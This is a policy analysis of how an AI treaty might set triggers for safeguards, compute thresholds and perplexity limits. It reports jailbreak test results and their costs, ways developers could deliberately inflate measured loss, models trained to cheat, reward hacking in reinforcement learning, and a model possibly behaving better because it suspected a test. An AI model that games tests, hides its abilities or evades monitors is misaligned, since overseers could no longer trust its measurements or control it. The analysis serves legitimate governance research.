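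Whether a model passes a safety test depends on the choice of questions as well as the pass mark. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, even without its other safeguards. When SecureBio tested a safeguarded version with its own list, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so both results could be right. But if a treaty set the pass mark at 95 percent, Astra would pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's.

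FAR.AI has published a candidate for such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It defines the attacks a leading model should withstand and draws only on defenses that some developers already use, so no company can object that it is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. Developers can train their models against any attack on a published list, so inspectors would need to keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI does.

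OpenAI already uses the third form internally. Its Safety Advisory Group received a confidential report on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. A treaty would give that decision to a regulator. The regulator could consider how the protections work together, such as whether quick bans make up for a classifier that misses some misuse, which testing one component would not show. AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025. But two competent regulators could read the same report and disagree, and better drafting would not prevent that. A measured standard is more promising between rival states, because they can agree on most of the judgment calls before anyone tests a particular model.

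### How hard current safeguards are to defeat

AISI tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. It had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Later tests gave more varied results.

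| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2024–2025 | Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other | Universal jailbreaks for both |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, weapons questions | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | One serious vulnerability, but no attack that worked on all eight questions |
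| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | $58 | Universal jailbreak in every field tested |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | Universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated at over $14,000 | No universal jailbreak found |
| Four private firms working for OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

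The tests define success differently, so their figures can't be combined into a single ranking. FAR.AI's dollar amounts also assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the gap between companies is far too large to be explained by differences in method. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. A mandate could therefore achieve a lot just by bringing the weakest companies up to the level of the strongest.

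Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed to defeat safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A treaty should therefore require a separate test result for each kind of weapon.

A passing result can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside their paid testing program found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version that had withstood testing within the program. A treaty would need to let inspectors repeat the test whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack.

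Strong safeguards now need much less computing to run. The 2025 classifiers increased computing by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. The 2026 system flagged 0.05 percent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic and needs about 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation.

False refusals affect biologists more than most users. SecureBio found that Astra refused 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1 percent for its predecessor. Anthropic chose to let Fable 5.1's classifiers keep blocking some harmless requests because the model's greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin. A standard based on measurements should therefore also limit false refusals, because otherwise a developer could pass by refusing every question about biology.

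### What a 99 percent classifier achieves

Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 1 percent for one attempt, about 10 percent for 10, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. The chance would be higher for attackers who learn from their failures and lower for those whose request the classifier recognizes every time.

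Banning accounts makes it much harder for an attacker to get an answer. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance that anything gets through first is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. The attacker would need 14 accounts for an even chance of one answer, and identity checks make that many accounts hard to obtain. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help with several steps.

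The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, 100 of them are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of those. The two middle rows use the 2025 and 2026 refusal rates as false-alarm rates, as if every refusal had been a mistake.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
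|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.38 percent | 38,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 0.05 percent | 5,000 | 2 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1,000 | 9 percent |

Even at the 2026 rate, the classifier would block about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. A company that banned users after a single block would mostly punish innocent people.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a request, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests. Inspectors therefore have to measure the rates of false alarms and misses at the same threshold. They should also record a digital fingerprint of the tested classifier and its settings and check it against the system in daily use, so that a developer can't pass the test with a stricter version than the one it sells.

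### Safeguards on chemistry tools

The expert group whose report the OPCW published in March 2026 considered similar protections for AI tools that design molecules or plan how to make them. It cited a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons. The group also warned that people might misuse such tools by accident, through ignorance or by trusting the results too much.

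The group identified three measures that suppliers could take: verifying who their users are and, where appropriate, why they want access; blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals; and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But the group did not propose making these measures compulsory. It recommended that the OPCW keep a list of suppliers, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and make those suppliers aware of the risks.

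The group also worried about automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. A customer may never handle the chemicals or equipment, so authorities who monitor purchases of either see only part of the activity. The group expects controls on who can log in and submit work to become more important. An inspector could check a laboratory's customer records and job logs no matter which AI model designed the experiment, even if the customer had downloaded the model.

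### Why open weights hardly fit

A requirement for safeguards works best when the developer runs the model on its own machines. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or customers to vet. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Requiring effective safeguards on a dangerous model would therefore, in practice, forbid publishing its weights.

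A treaty that covers only hosted models would mainly delay misuse. In a 2026 comparison of hacking ability, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments could use those months to repair software and prepare other defenses, but after that an attacker could get a similar ability from a model with no working safeguards.

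## Using training compute as the trigger

Safeguards do little once anyone can download a model's weights, so some drafters want a rule that applies before the model exists. Such a rule needs a trigger, which is a measured condition at which a duty or ban takes effect. The usual trigger is training compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the appeal of using training compute as the trigger. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before it starts, and a cloud company can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's data or code. More compute generally makes a model more capable, so a developer who uses less to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model. The largest runs are also hard to hide. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take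 at least 200,000 chips.

### Counting the operations

The standard estimate needs only two facts about a model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the 6. For two models that each train on 15 trillion tokens:

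- 70 billion weights: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 400 billion weights: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and so places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as Schwab and colleagues note, and so did a US executive order that has since been revoked. The smaller model is below both thresholds. The larger model's training compute is more than three times the European threshold but only about a third of California's.

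An inspector can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which implies the chips averaged about a third of their top speed. If the gap between the two figures were much larger than normal inefficiency explains, the inspector would ask what else the chips had been used for.

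Outsiders without such records can easily misjudge whether a model crosses a compute threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores. In trials, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put one of Meta's Llama 3 models at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, when the actual figure was 6.3 × 10^24, below it.

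### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, much as a clinic may screen everyone over 50 for a disease before deciding whom to treat. Tests of each model would then help determine which protections it needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

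Using a compute threshold as a filter for further testing, rather than as a ban, limits the damage when compute is a poor proxy for danger. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would keep everyone from having the model. Both miss dangerous models below the threshold, but a government that relies on a filter is less likely to think it has dealt with the danger.

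The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects fixed thresholds altogether. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects thresholds written into law to fail. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but think this criticism overlooks how regulators use it. Their defense works for the European threshold, which mainly leads to more scrutiny, but it does not justify a ban.

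### Compute as a ban

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty that does use compute for a ban. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can do it safely. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets three thresholds:

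| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval and is monitored |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the developer would provide its training code, access to all its data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and then approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

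The cap is far below the amount of compute developers now use for training. The 70-billion-weight model in the example above would need six times as much compute as the cap allows. According to the draft, an estimated 50 to 100 existing models were already over the cap by mid-2025, though people could keep using them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

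The MIRI researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they cap training compute instead. They concede that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and they call their figure a gamble. They set it low because they think too high a cap could be catastrophic. Baker and colleagues set no cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only four of them set one, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators would have to settle this thousandfold disagreement, because scientific evidence cannot yet do so.

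In the conference version of the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the powers the treaty gives them. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative, a race to superintelligence, is more dangerous.

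### How low a cap inspectors could check

A low cap is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it is much harder to enforce. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 1,000 could do it in about 12 days. A site that size is a tenth as large as the smallest one Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor groups as small as 16 chips.

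The operator of a large, declared data center could hide a forbidden run among permitted work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that too little chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. At the speed MIRI assumes, a data center with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. With a cap of 10^24, its operator would therefore have to account for all but about 0.03 percent of a year's work. With a cap of 10^27, almost a third of the year could remain unexplained. Restricting the connections between groups of chips would help enforce the lower cap without relying on the records.

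The MIRI draft also needs a second ban, on research that would let developers get more from each operation, because otherwise models could keep improving under the cap. Inspectors would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers and checking code against the approved list. Deciding which research counts would require a great deal of judgment, so checking compliance would involve more than counting operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that states may refuse to open classified research programs to inspection, and that tracking human researchers will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

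### What compute cannot distinguish

Two models can have the same training compute and pose very different dangers. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2 as well as models that write software.

Compute is an even worse predictor of deception and power-seeking, because it tracks a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to a model's training compute, so gpt-oss-120b and the version that Redwood Research trained to cheat would normally be on the same side of any threshold.

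Biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI found none above 10^25 FLOP, and ESM3, a leading model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). Restoring capabilities that a developer has filtered out takes far less compute, too little for any practical threshold to catch. Maiwald and colleagues did it for $80 or less, which would buy at most about 8 × 10^19 FLOP at MIRI's price of a million dollars for 10^24. That is less than a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty's monitoring starts.

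### Why the same threshold allows more each year

As training methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Researchers agree that this is happening quickly but disagree about the rate. A widely cited 2024 study put the rate at about threefold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models fell between 2023 and 2025, and found a rate of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how it combined the data.

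These rates determine how long a threshold remains useful. If the required compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log 10 / log *r* years to fall tenfold and twice as long to fall a hundredfold.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
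| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with a run at the European threshold of 10^25. If it fell a hundredfold, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, the amount banned under the MIRI draft, with only 10^22 FLOP. The draft requires no approval for a run of that size.

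Some evidence suggests that these figures overstate the problem for a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains depend on scale like this, a small project under the cap would benefit less from them than a large company does. But the researchers ran no experiments above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, which can help small projects too.

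Distillation weakens the link further. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one gets much of the benefit of the large model's compute without repeating its training. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, yet they recommend counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning uses little compute and many companies do it. They wrote this in May 2024, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning much more important. Ho says companies still publish too little to show how much compute reinforcement learning now takes. The AI Act's recitals suggest counting this compute, along with compute used to generate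 training data. The MIRI draft has a separate cap for later training but applies it to each run, so negotiators would need to specify whether several smaller runs count together toward the cap.

A training threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model may do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough extra compute at run time. Barnett replies that if dangerous results take that much compute at run time, they may be possible only in large data centers that inspectors already watch. This is less reassuring if efficiency keeps improving.

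### Moving the threshold and adding other criteria

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can change the number, but there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same abilities. Companies are also training more large models, so a regulator with limited staff will want to raise it.

Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The first model it knew of above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

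*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. This would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a regulator that wants to examine only the leading models. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because the permitted compute would rise with every new record while each operation also yielded more capability.

Changing a treaty's threshold also takes agreement. The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction. Even so, an emergency change would be much faster than the one that added Novichok to the chemical weapons schedules.

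Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept that thresholds identify dangerous models imperfectly and propose ways for the law to close the gaps. Adding other criteria can catch models that a single number misses. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and *The Case for ESM3* argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, partly because the Act's criteria mention biological sequences. The Commission would first have to find that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities, which takes judgment. The revoked US order avoided the need for that judgment by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

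An illustrative rule combining these ideas could read: "No developer may start a training run that will bring a model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^23 if more than half its training data is biological sequences, without first registering the run." An inspector could record the number of weights and tokens, the chips used, the share of biological data and the date of registration. Deciding how much earlier compute to include in the total would take judgment, for instance when a developer trains on answers that another company's model generated for its customers.

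## Defining the forbidden system by measured performance

Training compute measures what goes into a model. A drafter could instead measure how well the model performs and forbid any that exceeds a set level. Governments have long used performance limits in export controls, which are rules for licensing sales of sensitive goods abroad. Officials fear that a buyer will put a nuclear warhead on a rocket, but they can't know the buyer's plans, so they judge the rocket by how far it flies and how much it carries.

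### 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms

Seven governments, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. The regime is voluntary and has no inspectors, and each member applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws. The strictest part, Category I, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports, even when the buyer wants a rocket to launch satellites.

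The founders chose 500 kilograms as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometers as the shortest range that would matter strategically in the smallest regions where someone might use one.

The words "capable of" keep sellers from avoiding the rule by advertising a short range. A rocket with a lighter payload flies farther, and engineers can calculate how much farther. If one ignores air resistance and assumes the fuel burns at once, a rocket's top speed *v* and range *R* are roughly:

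*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)  and  *R* = *v*² / *g*

Here *u* is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass with and without fuel, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket with 1,950 kilograms of fuel, a 1,000-kilogram body and an exhaust speed of 2,300 meters per second flies 250 kilometers with a 1,000-kilogram warhead, which looks permissible. With a 500-kilogram warhead, the same rocket flies about 375 kilometers, so it belongs in Category I. Iraq used this trade-off in the 1980s to roughly double the range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles by lightening the warhead and adding fuel.

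The regime's technical annex defines range as the farthest a missile's design allows it to fly with full tanks on the best trajectory, disregarding any limits imposed by software or radio links. Governments still argue about the range of particular missiles, but a formula and a flight test can settle the question.

Sellers also design missiles to fall just under both limits. Russia, for example, offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 kilometers and a payload of 480 kilograms. The members added a second test in 1993 to cover such cases. They now also presume against exporting a missile of any size if they believe the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction. That test requires judgment about purpose, much like the broad ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

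Drones fit the categories poorly because the founders had written the rule for one-way weapons. The American Reaper drone carries about 1,700 kilograms and flies more than 1,800 kilometers, so it fell into the same category as a ballistic missile, although it is slow and normally returns to base. American manufacturers lost sales to China, which is not a member. In July 2020 the US government announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour as Category II, which is less restricted. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers, flies well over 1,000 kilometers, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms, far too light for Category I.

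The numbers were still a good proxy for the danger the founders had in mind, but they did less to prevent it. North Korea never joined, and it built long-range missiles and sold missiles to others.

### Computers and chips

Computers were harder to regulate by performance because they improved quickly. In the 1990s governments used a formula called composite theoretical performance, which estimated a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the United States required a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. In 1999 Apple advertised that its new desktop computer was so fast the government classed it as a weapon. By January 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a hundred times what it had been in 1996.

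The formula itself also went out of date, partly because buyers could link many cheap computers together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that has coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods since 1996, agreed in December 2005 to replace it with adjusted peak performance:

APP = Σ *w* × *r*

For each processor, *r* is the peak speed in trillions of high-precision operations per second. The weight *w* is 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed for scientific work, and 0.3 for others. The limit started at 0.75 and had reached 70 by the early 2020s.

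American controls on AI chips have gone through several formulas much faster. The rule of October 7, 2022 scored chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a connection speed of 400. It later sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

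In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, below the relevant limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training, but it could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it good at running finished models. Neither formula counted memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 as well.

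Designing a product just under a limit is legal, and it may show that the limit is working, since the buyer gets a weaker product. But the A800 and H20 were weaker mainly on the measures in the formula. A missile designer has less freedom, because any change that lets a rocket carry a warhead farther also increases its measured range.

### Whether an AI score can do the work of range

Missile range works as a legal parameter because it is physically tied to the danger, other countries can observe it in test flights, and it changes slowly enough that the limits set in 1987 are still in use. Chip performance is less closely tied to danger and changes much faster, but anyone who buys a chip can measure it.

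No comparable law connects an AI model's test score to the harm it could do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2025) gives part of the reason, which is that researchers can predict how larger training runs improve pre-training performance, but not how they change the abilities people care about. Test scores also lack a unit like the one for range, where doubling the number doubles the distance. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that scoring 6 out of 10 instead of 4 does not make someone 50 percent better at mathematics. Combining many tests into an index does not solve this, because the designers' assumptions determine how much ability each point represents.

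A model's performance is also easy to hide, because other states can't see a model improve inside a data center. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2, and outsiders learned this only because the company published it.

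AI does worst on the rate of change. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and leading models solved less than 2 percent of them when it appeared in November 2024. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected models to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. If negotiators had set a limit of 50 percent, thinking it was far off, the leading models would have been well past it before the forecast date. Raising the limit would not have solved the problem, because a test on which models already score 94 percent can barely distinguish today's best model from a much stronger one.

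A treaty could provide for harder tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones, but someone would have to write the new tests and decide which score on them matches the old limit. Even METR, a specialist testing organization, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

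### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed a measure with no such ceiling in sight. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes (2026) in a piece of the same title, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each limit.

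To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.58 and a perplexity of about 1.8. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it on a base model, before reinforcement learning.

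OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as perplexity scores, but they must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity can't fall below 1.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought. Such a limit is attractive for an inspector because one number covers a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. The number also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took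 less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

But the proposal is not yet a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

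Choosing a number would be difficult because nobody knows which abilities come with which score. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. There may be little time to find out. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.732 to 0.7 would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate and less than three months at the new one.

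These rates come from only 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though its author doubts this.

### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which 机器之心 reports as follows:

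| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same thing, with nearly identical losses but index scores that rose from 130 to 140.5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pre-training runs.

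A cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity became more capable over time at 52 percent of the rate of the best open-weight models. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would slow progress that much, especially once it had forced companies to put all their effort into other methods.

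Kaplan also objects that a developer can raise its model's measured loss without making the product worse. It could change how training winds down, add other training objectives, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable.

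This kind of cheating is very effective. Suppose a developer makes its model assign a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand. Each such token adds about 20.7 to the total, so the average rises by about 0.021. That would offset nearly a year of OpenAI's progress at the pre-2026 rate, and users might never notice.

Developers' scores are also hard to compare, even when reported honestly. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their log-perplexity because it is averaged over tokens. If two models give a sentence the same probability of one in 10,000, the log-perplexity is 2.3 for a model that splits it into four tokens and 1.8 for one that splits it into five. An inspectorate could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same secret text.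 It would have to write or collect the text after training ended, so that no model had seen it.

Kaplan's last objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pre-training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked flawed ones to some of its recent incidents. It also compared four models given the same later training. In automated audits, scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

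Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks the monitors will improve along with the models.

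Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the finished model's score on a capability index, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index score is harder to lower deliberately, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or make the model underperform only in tests. But the score is available only after the stage of training that both companies regard as risky. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures, though weaker than some alternatives.

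Like a compute threshold, a performance limit could hold back models that are good enough at hacking or AI research to be dangerous, but it would do little about deception.

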